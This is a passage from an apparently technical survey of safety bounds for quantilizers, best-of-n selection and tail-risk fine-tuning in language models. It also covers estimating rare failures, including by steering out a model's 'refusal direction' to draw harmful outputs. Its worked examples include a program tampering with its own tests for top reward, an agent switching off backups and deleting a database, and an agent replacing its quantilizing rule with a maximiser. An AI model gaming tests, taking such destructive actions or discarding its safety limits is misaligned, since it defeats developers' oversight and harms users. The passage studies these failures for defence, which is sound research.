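If earlier training used the same reward model, the remaining failures are also likely to score high, which makes them the worst kind for selection. In the programming example, a model fine-tuned with β = 2 writes the harmful program, which still has the highest score, 0.17% of the time. Sampling from the top tenth of this model's outputs would return it 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.001% for the top tenth of the original model's outputs.

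## Repeated selection and training a model to imitate it

The bounds for quantilizers and best-of-n cover a single choice from a fixed base distribution. In practice, a service answers millions of requests, an agent chooses at every step, and developers often train a model on the selected outputs and then select from the new model. How much this weakens the bounds depends mainly on whether the harm from separate choices adds up or comes from a combination of choices.

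### Separate tasks

Suppose a quantilizer writes T programs for unrelated customers, and the total harm is the sum of what each program does on its own. Each program has an expected hidden cost of at most k/q, so the expected total is at most

T × k/q

The programs' expected harms add even when the harms are correlated. Without selection, T programs from the base distribution have a total expected harm of T × k, and selection still multiplies this total by at most 1/q. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, a thousand programs have a total expected harm of at most 100 with selection, compared with 10 without it.

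Each request uses up part of a fixed allowance for harm, though. Suppose the base distribution produces a harmful program once in a million draws, and the developers will accept one harmful program on average over the life of the service. They can use q = 0.01 for 10,000 requests or q = 0.1 for 100,000, but for a million requests they can't select at all.

### Successive steps of one task

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A small example shows how this can happen. A trading system decides each day how much stock to sell. Under the base distribution, it sells heavily with probability 0.1 on any day, and heavy selling gets the highest proxy reward. One day of heavy selling does no damage, but six in a row crash the market. Sampling from the base distribution therefore causes a crash once in a million six-day periods.

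A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions each day sells heavily every day, so the crash is certain. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the density ratios multiply too:

largest density ratio over T steps ≤ (1/q)^T

With q = 0.1 and six steps, the limit is a million, which is just enough to make a one-in-a-million sequence certain. The steps can also happen at the same time. Six copies of the system, each choosing for a different market, would have the same effect if the crash required all six to sell.

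An early choice can also change how dangerous later ones are. Suppose an agent's base model switches off the backups in one task in 1,000, then deletes the database in one in 1,000 of those tasks, so it does both in one task in a million. If both actions rank at the top, sampling from the top 1% at each step raises each probability to 10%, and the agent does both in 1% of tasks. That is 10,000 times the base rate, although a single selection with q = 0.01 can raise a probability by a factor of at most 100.

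### Whole trajectories or single steps

A system can avoid the multiplication by generating complete trajectories (sequences of actions) and selecting among them once. In the trading example, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of six-day plans causes a crash at most once in 100,000 periods.

The next table compares the two approaches on a six-step task. Each step's score is an independent standard normal variable, and the proxy reward is the sum of the six scores. The system is given the cut-offs and draws samples until one passes.

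| Selection rule | Steps generated, on average | Largest density ratio | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of whole trajectories | 60 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Top tenth at every step | 60 | 1,000,000 | 10.5 |
| Top 68% at every step | 9 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Top millionth of whole trajectories | 6 million | 1,000,000 | 12.1 |

For the same largest ratio, selecting whole trajectories gives the higher score, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies. Selecting at every step is attractive because it gets most of the score of the top millionth of trajectories with one hundred-thousandth of the computation, and it has the same worst case.

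Developers who select at every step of a 100-step task can discard only the lowest-scoring 2.3% of options each time to keep the overall ratio at 10.

Whole-trajectory selection requires that the discarded trajectories have no outside effects. A coding agent can make ten attempts in isolated copies of a project and let the developers keep one, but it can't send a customer ten different emails and keep the best. If the harm happens while an attempt is running, making ten attempts causes ten times the expected harm of one, before any selection takes place.

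### Best-of-n on blocks of text

In text generation, block-wise best-of-n is a method between these two. The system draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this from there until the text ends. The reward model has to score unfinished text, and ideally its score should predict the reward of the finished answer.

Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL(π, π0) ≤ (average number of blocks) × (ln n − (n − 1)/n)

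The proof splits the KL divergence of the whole text into the divergence of the first block plus the average divergence of what follows it. The usual best-of-n formula bounds the first term, and the same argument applies to each later block in turn. The result holds for any way of scoring partial text.

The KL limit grows in proportion to the number of blocks, while the largest density ratio can grow exponentially, to n raised to that number. For a 200-token answer in blocks of 20 tokens:

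| Method | KL limit (nats) | Limit on the density ratio | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 on the whole answer | 0.64 | 4 | 800 |
| Best-of-4 on each of ten blocks | 6.36 | 1,048,576 | 800 |
| Best-of-1,575 on the whole answer | 6.36 | 1,575 | 315,000 |

Beirami and colleagues report that block-wise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller. But comparing the methods by KL divergence leaves out the worst case. The last two rows have the same KL limit, yet the limit on the density ratio is more than 600 times larger for the block-wise method.

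Many failures become more likely by much less than a factor of a million. If a leaked password fits in one block, and the base model's chance of leaking it in each block is at most p regardless of the earlier blocks, then block-wise best-of-4 leaks it with probability at most 10 × 4p, or 40p. Best-of-4 on the whole answer has the same limit, since the base model may leak the password somewhere in the answer with probability up to 10p. The larger factor matters for failures spread over many blocks, such as a long misleading argument in which every paragraph scores slightly better than an accurate one would.

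### Quantilizing over states

Another approach is to limit how often an agent ends up in each situation. A finite Markov decision process is a model of a sequential task with a fixed list of states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. Suppose the hidden cost depends only on the state and adds up over time. A *quantilal* policy is one that maximises

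average reward − η × M

Here M is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time the policy spends in a state to the share the base policy spends there. Later steps count for less in both shares. The weight η sets how much reward the developers would give up for a better worst case.

Since costs add up over time, the policy's average cost is at most M times the base policy's, however many steps there are. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time with the backups off, a policy with M = 10 spends at most 1% of its time that way. The agent's actions only partly control which states it reaches, so it usually can't sample from a top fraction of them. This policy therefore has no simple description like the original quantilizer's. But *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that an algorithm can find one exactly in polynomial time, meaning the computation grows no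 faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that each step counts for a constant fraction of the one before.

Defining the states is difficult. In the trading example, the state has to record how many days in a row the system has sold heavily, or the crash isn't a property of any state. Developers can easily add a small counter if they know what to count. If they don't, the state has to include the whole history, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already has 2.5 billion possible histories of length two.

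*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives an example of why it matters whether an agent randomises over actions or states. One state has an accurate reward of just under 1, and another has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Of 100 actions, one leads to the good state and the rest lead to the corrupt one. An agent that sometimes acts at random reaches the corrupt state with 99 in 100 of its random actions, and otherwise goes there on purpose. The paper's quantilising agent picks one of the two states at random and stays there, so on average it gets about half of the available true reward. It explores at random first but selects a state by reward only once, so there are no ratios to multiply. Its advantage also depends on being able to reach any state it picks and stay there.

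### Agents that take many actions

Step-by-step selection keeps a useful guarantee under one strong condition. Suppose that after every possible history, the probability that the base model's next action does harm is at most p. Each selected action then does harm with probability at most p/q, and a run of T actions does so with probability at most

T × p/q

If p is one in a million and q is 0.1, a run of 1,000 actions has at most a 1% chance of causing harm. The backup example breaks the condition, because once the backups are off, the probability of harm is one in 1,000 rather than one in a million.

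A low average failure rate is much weaker than this. Developers measure the average over histories that the base model usually produces, and selection moves the agent towards histories that it rarely produces. Those are also the histories for which imitation training had the fewest examples. (An agent with a KL budget for its whole lifetime can exploit the same weakness by saving the budget for a few decisive steps.)

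In long tasks, developers can limit the total density ratio and choose where to use selection. A limit of 100 allows two steps selected at q = 0.1, with ordinary sampling for all other steps, or one selection among complete plans at q = 0.01. Choosing a plan counts as one selection only if the agent carries it out without selecting again.

An agent with enough freedom could also change its own selection rule. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Suppose the base model would replace the rule with a maximiser once in a million actions, regardless of its earlier actions. With q = 0.1, the probability that the agent does so within 10,000 actions could be as high as nearly 10%, and the bound would not cover its actions after that.

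Demski and Garrabrant also describe how lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until a failure that may come suddenly. Repetition makes the limit on harm far more sensitive to q. Halving q doubles the limit for one choice, but multiplies it by 64 for six successive choices.

### Training on the winners

Drawing n outputs for every answer takes a lot of compute, so developers often train a model to directly produce the kind of output that would be selected. In the simplest version, they run best-of-n on a large set of prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected answers. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta did this with Llama 2, an open model from 2023.

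Let πn be the best-of-n distribution and πθ the trained model. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −ln πθ(y) over the winners, which equals a constant plus KL(πn, πθ). A perfect fit would make πθ equal to πn, so the factor-n bound would also hold for πθ.

Developers can also minimise the divergence in the other direction, KL(πθ, πn). Since best-of-n has a density ratio of n × u^(n−1) for an output at reward quantile u, this is the same as maximising

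(n − 1) × E_πθ[ln u] − KL(πθ, π0)

This is KL-regularised fine-tuning with ln u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* uses this objective. Its exact optimum is again πn, whose largest ratio is n.

Beirami and colleagues note that several of these methods let n take fractional values. Although it is impossible to draw 2.5 outputs, a model can be trained to approximate the distribution that the formula gives at n = 2.5.

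### Why the bound does not survive training

Both objectives are averages, so the divergence can be small even when the trained model's probability for a rare output differs from the target's by a large factor. Suppose the base model fails once in a million draws, and training gets to within 0.1 nats of the best-of-10 distribution. For a 200-token answer, that is an error of 0.0005 nats per token.

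| Policy | Highest possible failure rate | Increase over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best-of-10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| Trained, with KL(πθ, πn) = 0.1 | 1.6% | about 16,000 times |
| Trained, with KL(πn, πθ) = 0.1 | 9.5% | about 95,000 times |

These are worst cases. A well-trained model may fail far less often than this, and may fail less often than the base model. But developers can't tell from the loss whether it does, and they usually can't tell from the training data either. With 10,000 prompts and ten draws for each, there is only about a 10% chance that a one-in-a-million failure appears even once in the data, whether selected or rejected. If it doesn't appear, the new failure rate depends entirely on how the network generalises from other outputs.

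Best-of-10 sampling can make an answer at most ten times as probable. A model trained to imitate it can easily exceed that limit when it generalises, because it learns changes to the probabilities of tokens, and these multiply along a text. Suppose winning answers contain a reassuring phrase slightly more often than losing ones, and the model learns to make the phrase 1.5 times as likely wherever it fits. A strange answer that repeats the phrase 20 times could then become about 3,300 times as probable, if the probabilities of its other tokens stayed the same.

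Carey's quantilizers were networks that imitated the top fraction of human play, but his experiments compare reward scores. They do not measure how often rare failures occurred before and after training, so they do not show whether a factor such as 1/q roughly holds in practice.

### Three rounds of best-of-10

Developers can repeat the process by sampling from the trained model, selecting again and training again. Suppose each round imitates best-of-10 perfectly and the reward model stays the same. After the first round, an output's reward falls at or below the original model's u-quantile with probability u^10. This probability becomes u^100 after the second round and u^1000 after the third. Three rounds of best-of-10 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-1,000.

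| Rounds | Equivalent n | Largest density ratio | KL from the original (nats) | Sum of each round's KL (nats) | Most failures per million (base: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 2.81 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.21 | 1,000 |

The nominal ratio after three rounds is 1,000, although the developers draw only 30 outputs per prompt. As with repeated fine-tuning, adding up the divergences of the separate rounds understates the total change. The sum is 4.21 nats, while the true divergence is 5.91 nats.

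Changing the reward model between rounds can help, because a failure's probability is multiplied by the full 1,000 only if the failure ranks at the top every time. If the first reward model ranks it at the top and the second ranks it at the median of the new model's outputs, its probability is multiplied by 10 and then by 0.02, which makes it rarer than it was at first. Retraining the reward model on the same kind of comparisons may not help, because the new one may make the same mistakes.

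With imperfect training, the density ratio can exceed the nominal 1,000, because each round selects from whatever the last round produced, including failures that training introduced. If the first round creates a new kind of failure that occurs once in 100,000 draws and scores highly, two further rounds can raise its rate to about one in 1,000. The original model may have given this failure zero probability, which would make its density ratio infinite.

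### Putting a limit back

Developers who keep the original model can restore a hard limit when they sample. The system draws an output y from the trained model, computes its probability under both models, and accepts it with probability

min(1, M × π0(y)/πθ(y))

If the sampler rejects an output, it draws another. When a fraction Z of outputs pass, no accepted output is more than M/Z times as probable as under the original model. With M = 20 and 80% of outputs passing, the limit is 25. Nobody has to recognise the failures for this to work, and having a second model read one answer usually takes much less computation than generating ten answers.

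The limit is useful only if Z stays reasonably high. Small changes in a trained model's token probabilities accumulate over a long answer. An average shift of 0.02 nats per token over 200 tokens adds up to 4 nats, or a factor of 55. At M = 20, the system would then reject many harmless answers, and developers would have to either raise the limit or use more computation.

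## Measuring rare failures and training against them

A cap on the density ratio limits how much selection can multiply the base model's failure rate, but developers still have to estimate that rate. Most tests are far too small to do this when failures are rare.

### What plain sampling can show

Suppose developers draw N outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np), which falls to 5% when Np is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/N, so finding no failures in 1,000 outputs is compatible with a true failure rate of 3 in 1,000. A single failure in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

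Suppose a developer wants to certify at most one failure in 10,000 under best-of-100. Best-of-n multiplies the failure rate by at most n, so it is enough to show that the base model's failure rate is at most one in a million, which takes 3 million draws without a failure. The developer could instead test 30,000 selected outputs directly, but each needs 100 draws, so the total is the same.

The direct test needs 30,000 judgements of harm instead of 3 million. It can also succeed when the base model fails more than once in a million draws, as long as the reward model ranks most of the failures low. But its result applies only to that reward model, while the result for the base model holds for any way of choosing among the 100 draws.

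Either test will reject many systems that meet the standard. A system whose failure rate is exactly the maximum allowed passes only 5% of the time, and its rate would have to be about 28 times lower to pass 90% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million outputs. If it misses half of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/N.

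### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Importance sampling needs fewer draws because it takes them from a different model, the *proposal*, which fails much more often. Let π be the model under test and ρ the proposal, and let h(y) be 1 if a judge calls output y harmful and 0 otherwise. With k draws from ρ, the estimate of π's failure rate is

(1/k) × Σ h(yi) × π(yi)/ρ(yi)

The estimate weights each harmful output by π(y)/ρ(y), its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the distribution it was sampled from. This makes the estimate right on average, because the expected value of each term is Σ ρ(y) × h(y) × π(y)/ρ(y), and ρ cancels to leave Σ h(y) × π(y), the real model's rate of harmful outputs.

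Suppose the real model fails once in a million draws, the proposal fails half the time, and every failure is 500,000 times as probable under the proposal. Then 500 draws contain about 250 failures. Weighting each by 1/500,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million, with a typical error of 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about 500 million draws for the same accuracy. In practice, the reduction in draws is much smaller, because the ratio of the two probabilities varies a lot from one failure to another.

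Angell and colleagues build their proposal without training, using activation steering, which changes the numbers a network computes in its layers (its activations) while it writes. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, average the activations for each set, and take the difference between the averages as a "refusal direction". They then remove part of the activations' component along this direction at every layer and token, which makes the model more willing to comply.

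Removing more of the component produces more harmful outputs, but it also takes the proposal further from the real model and makes the ratios more erratic. Two adjustments bring it closer again:

- **Mixing.** At each token, the proposal's probabilities are a weighted average of the steered model's and the real model's. If the real model has a weight of one half, no token can contribute a ratio above 2, although 20 tokens could still multiply to about a million.
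- **Switching.** The steered model writes only the first few tokens, and the real model writes the rest. The later tokens have the same probability under both models, so they cancel out of the ratio.

The ideal proposal distribution would be the real model restricted to its harmful outputs. This is truncation with harm as the score, and a single draw from it would give the exact failure rate. Because sampling from it is impractical, Angell and colleagues try random settings on a tenth of their requests, reweight the harmful outputs they find, and choose the settings that make those outputs most probable. They use one proposal for all the requests to a given model.

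They tested the method on five models and the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. Estimates from 1,000 steered draws generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary draws. They estimated that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws overall, with 500 enough to estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000. On harmless questions that invited flattery or invented facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarer behaviour.

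### Where the estimate can fail

The comparison left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary draws produced no harmful answer, so it tests the method only down to rates of about one in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, is five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

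The main danger is a kind of failure that steering doesn't make more common. Suppose the unsteered model gives dangerous instructions once in a million draws and leaks a password once in 100,000. Steering raises the first rate to one half and leaves the second unchanged. In 99% of tests with 1,000 steered draws, no leak appears, and the estimated total failure rate is about 11 times too low. In nearly all the others, one leak appears with a weight of about 1, and the estimate is about 90 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but developers usually run only one.

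Importance sampling also can't correct the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary output in 10,000, the estimated failure rate will include those mistakes. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible and that a capable enough misaligned system could hide harm from them. Their method also requires access to the model's weights.

Steered draws could also help test selection. For best-of-n, developers can multiply each term in the estimate by n × u^(n−1), where u is the output's reward quantile among ordinary draws for the same prompt. They can then estimate the failure rate for any n from the same harmful outputs. For an output near the 99th percentile and n = 100, estimating u from 10,000 ordinary draws would give this factor to within about 10%.

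### From tested prompts to untested ones

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to get around refusals. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite.

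The highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, but plain sampling confirmed the general effect. In a check on 100 requests with 100 draws each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites.

Developers therefore need the distribution of failure probabilities across prompts. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. Among n new prompts from the same source, at least one exceeds τ with probability

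1 − F(τ)^n

If one tested prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, then 5,000 new prompts have a 99.3% chance of including another. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewrites and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This test was fairly easy because the random split put rewrites of the same request in both groups. The method also can't predict a prompt worse than any in the sample used to estimate F.

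Going further requires extrapolation, and Jones and colleagues proposed a method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each tested prompt, they convert the failure probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and sort the scores. With M tested prompts, about i/(M + 1) of all prompts should score above the i-th highest. They plot the logarithm of this share against the score, fit a straight line to the top ten points and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect a roughly straight line for many distributions.

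In this made-up example, developers have tested about 1,000 prompts, so the last three rows are forecasts:

| Share of prompts | Score they exceed | Failure probability at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3.0 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in a million | −1.0 | 6.6% |

Nobody has seen a failure, but the worst prompt in a million is forecast to cause a failure in about 1 of every 15 draws. If the service uses best-of-10, that prompt could cause a failure about half the time.

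The forecast can be wrong if the line bends beyond the tested prompts. It is usually too low if users send a kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

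### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a set of prompts into a small "fit" set and a much larger "deployment" set. They draw the forecast line from the fit set and measure its squared error on the highest scores in the deployment set. They adjust the model to reduce that error, with an additional penalty to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

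The improvement factor is the original model's squared error in forecasting the highest held-out score, divided by the trained model's. The main language experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. The improvement factor was about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply minimised the risk. Both kinds of training reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a simulated navigation task with rare traps, the improvement factor was 14, about the same as for ordinary reward training.

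A model can become more predictable by failing more often, so a better forecast doesn't necessarily mean lower risk. In one run with a fixed split and no safeguard against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the worst leak probability on held-out prompts rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. In the main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore let each prompt influence training only in the direction that would lower its own risk score. This makes an increase in risk less likely but doesn't rule it out, because all prompts share the same network.

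A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 held-out sets.

The risk score covers only the first token of the reply, so a trained model could have learned to leak the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer continuations from versions of a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. If these count as independent draws, the 95% upper limit on the trained version's leak rate is about one in 2,700, a far weaker result than the first-token probabilities suggest.

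### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Other methods train the model to do better in its worst cases. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. For a fraction α, it is the average reward of the worst α of outcomes. Take two policies, each with five equally likely outcomes:

| Rewards | Average | CVaR, α = 0.4 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | −4 | −10 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

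The first policy has the higher average, but the second does much better in its worst two outcomes. If the worst α fraction ends partway through an outcome, only that part of the outcome's probability counts. With α = 0.3, the first policy's CVaR is (0.2 × −10 + 0.1 × 2)/0.3, or −6.

CVaR is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. This is the lowest average that any reweighting of the outcomes can reach with a density ratio of at most 1/α. A quantilizer instead gets the highest average reward possible with a density ratio of at most 1/q.

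CVaR gives a failure at most 1/α times its weight in the ordinary average. If a failure with a reward of −1,000 occurs once in a million draws, it lowers the average by 0.001 and CVaR at α = 0.1 by only about 0.01. A training batch will also almost never contain it. CVaR with α around 0.1 therefore acts on fairly common bad outputs, and a much smaller α requires far more samples.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses a broader family of risk measures, which average all the quantiles with chosen weights. It reports responses that are less harmful than those from a method that limits only average harm, and similarly helpful.

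### One model for several levels of caution

A model trained for one value of α may be too cautious for some uses and not cautious enough for others. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input. For each output, they define a regularised reward,

G(y) = U(y) − β × ln[π(y)/π0(y)]

and maximise the CVaR of G, averaged over prompts and over several values of α. A small extra network turns α into weights for five sets of adjustable parameters.

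Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and they also tested models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested values in between. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, an automated safety score gave these averages for Pythia-70M, with higher numbers being safer:

| Model | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
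|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The worst fifth of answers were much less safe after training for nearly the whole distribution than after training for the worst tenth. But the model trained only for α = 0.1 did almost as well as the adjustable one in both columns, so being able to change α added little on this task. It helped more in writing positive film reviews, where the most cautious model scored 0.79 at α = 0.8 and the adjustable one scored 0.90, although results varied a lot between training runs.

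The objective also has the same optimum for every α. That optimum is the exponentially tilted policy, which ordinary KL-regularised training shares. Under this policy, G equals β ln Z for every output, so the CVaR of G is β ln Z whatever the value of α. No policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the average of G, and the average never exceeds β ln Z. With unlimited training and a flexible enough network, changing α would make no difference. The differences in the experiments must come from the limits of real networks and training, which makes it hard to predict how they would change with larger models or longer runs.

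### Limits on how many outputs are bad

Developers may prefer to set a target for the lower tail directly. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this, called Quantile-Guided Alignment, in *Beyond Expectations*. Users specify the improvement they want at any quantile of one or more rewards, and the method adds terms to the usual training reward to enforce these targets. In experiments on conversation and code generation, it improved the chosen tails considerably while maintaining overall performance.

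Suppose 10% of outputs score below zero and developers want at most 5%. Under KL-regularised training, they can achieve this with an added term that subtracts 0.75β from the reward of every output below zero. All other outputs become only about 6% more probable. Even removing the whole bottom tenth would make the rest just 11% more probable. Cutting off the worst-scoring outputs therefore adds very little to the risk of failures that the score misses, unlike selecting only the top tenth.

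Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a similar idea to preserving safety that a model might lose in fine-tuning. They take a list of harmful prompts, each paired with a safe answer, and measure each answer's degradation, −ln[π(y)/π0(y)], where π0 is the model before fine-tuning. Their *chance constraint* allows at most a fraction α of the answers to degrade by more than τ. They use α = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, so at least 95% of the safe answers must keep at least 90% of their original probability.

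A count of violations has no useful gradient, so one training method replaces it with an upper limit that is smooth enough to have one. At each step, the method checks whether ordinary training would bring the model too close to violating that limit, and if so makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee that the model stays within the limit assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small batches. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step.

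They tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples for a new task, half of them harmful. A classifier then rated the answers to 700 harmful prompts. The table shows results for school maths problems:

| Model | Harmful before fine-tuning | After plain fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
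| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% |

The constraint prevented almost all of the increase in harm, but it lowered the smaller Qwen model's maths accuracy to 26.7%, compared with 63.3% without it. On Qwen-3.5-9B, another defence, SafeLoRA, had a lower rate of harmful answers on all three tasks tested, although Entesari and Fazlyab say that their method consistently outperforms earlier ones. They argue that defences like SafeLoRA achieve lower rates because the model learns less of the new task.

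The rates before fine-tuning are very high, and Llama's first round of safety training had raised its rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. A constraint relative to a reference model also preserves that model's faults. These experiments can't provide evidence about rare failures, because even 700 harmless answers would only show that the rate is below about 0.4%.

The constraint sets a lower limit on the density ratio of listed safe answers, not an upper limit on the ratio of every output. If the listed answers to a prompt together have 1% of the probability, the model can still redistribute the other 99% freely.

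### Harm that nobody scored

All of these training methods need someone to score the harm or list the safe answers. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) partly address faulty scores by calibrating an automated harm score against human judgements, with high-confidence guarantees for measures such as CVaR. But the human judges still have to recognise the harm. A density ratio limit needs no harm score, as the quantilizer's cost bound shows, provided that the base model rarely does the harmful thing.

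Caution about a measured reward can even make unmeasured harm more common. In the programming example, one program in a million gets the highest score, 20, by tampering with its tests. Suppose developers maximise the average reward of the worst tenth of outputs, minus β times the KL divergence:

| Objective | Harmful programs in a billion, β = 2 | Harmful programs in a billion, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
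| Average reward, KL penalty | 1,741,000 | 468,000,000 |
| Average of the worst tenth, KL penalty | 2,000 | nearly 1,000,000,000 |

With β = 2, the cautious objective only removes the lowest-scoring half of the programs, so harmful ones become twice as common. With β = 1, it favours a policy that tampers almost every time, because it counts only the worst tenth of a policy's programs. A policy that tampers half the time still has ordinary programs in its worst tenth, while the worst tenth of one that always tampers scores 20.

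*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues that a KL penalty may not be enough when developers need to control risk tightly. It adds risk measures that apply throughout a sequence, but these again depend on what the preference data capture.

Developers can combine a tail objective with a limit on the density ratio. If the tail objective uses the same reward as the quantilizer, the quantilizer is already the best policy. Under a limit of 1/q, no policy can score above any threshold t more often than the quantilizer does, so the quantilizer has the highest CVaR for every α as well as the highest average. In the programming example with q = 0.1, the worst tenth of its outputs have an average score of 8.

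A separate harm score is more useful. If a harm classifier accepts a share s of the base model's outputs, best-of-n sampling from the accepted outputs has a density ratio of at most n/s relative to the base model. With s = 0.95 and n = 10, the classifier removes the harm it detects, and any other failure becomes at most about 10.5 times as common. On a prompt where only 1% of outputs pass, the limit for the same n is 1,000, so the system should decline to answer or use a smaller n.

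Developers can limit how common unscored failures become in a model fine-tuned with one of the tail objectives by rejecting some of its outputs, as they can for a model trained to imitate best-of-n. With the same settings (M = 20 and 80% of outputs passing), these failures are at most 25 times as common as in the base model. Rejection makes each output at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as probable as it was under the fine-tuned model, so the failures that fine-tuning reduced become at most 25% more common than they were before rejection.
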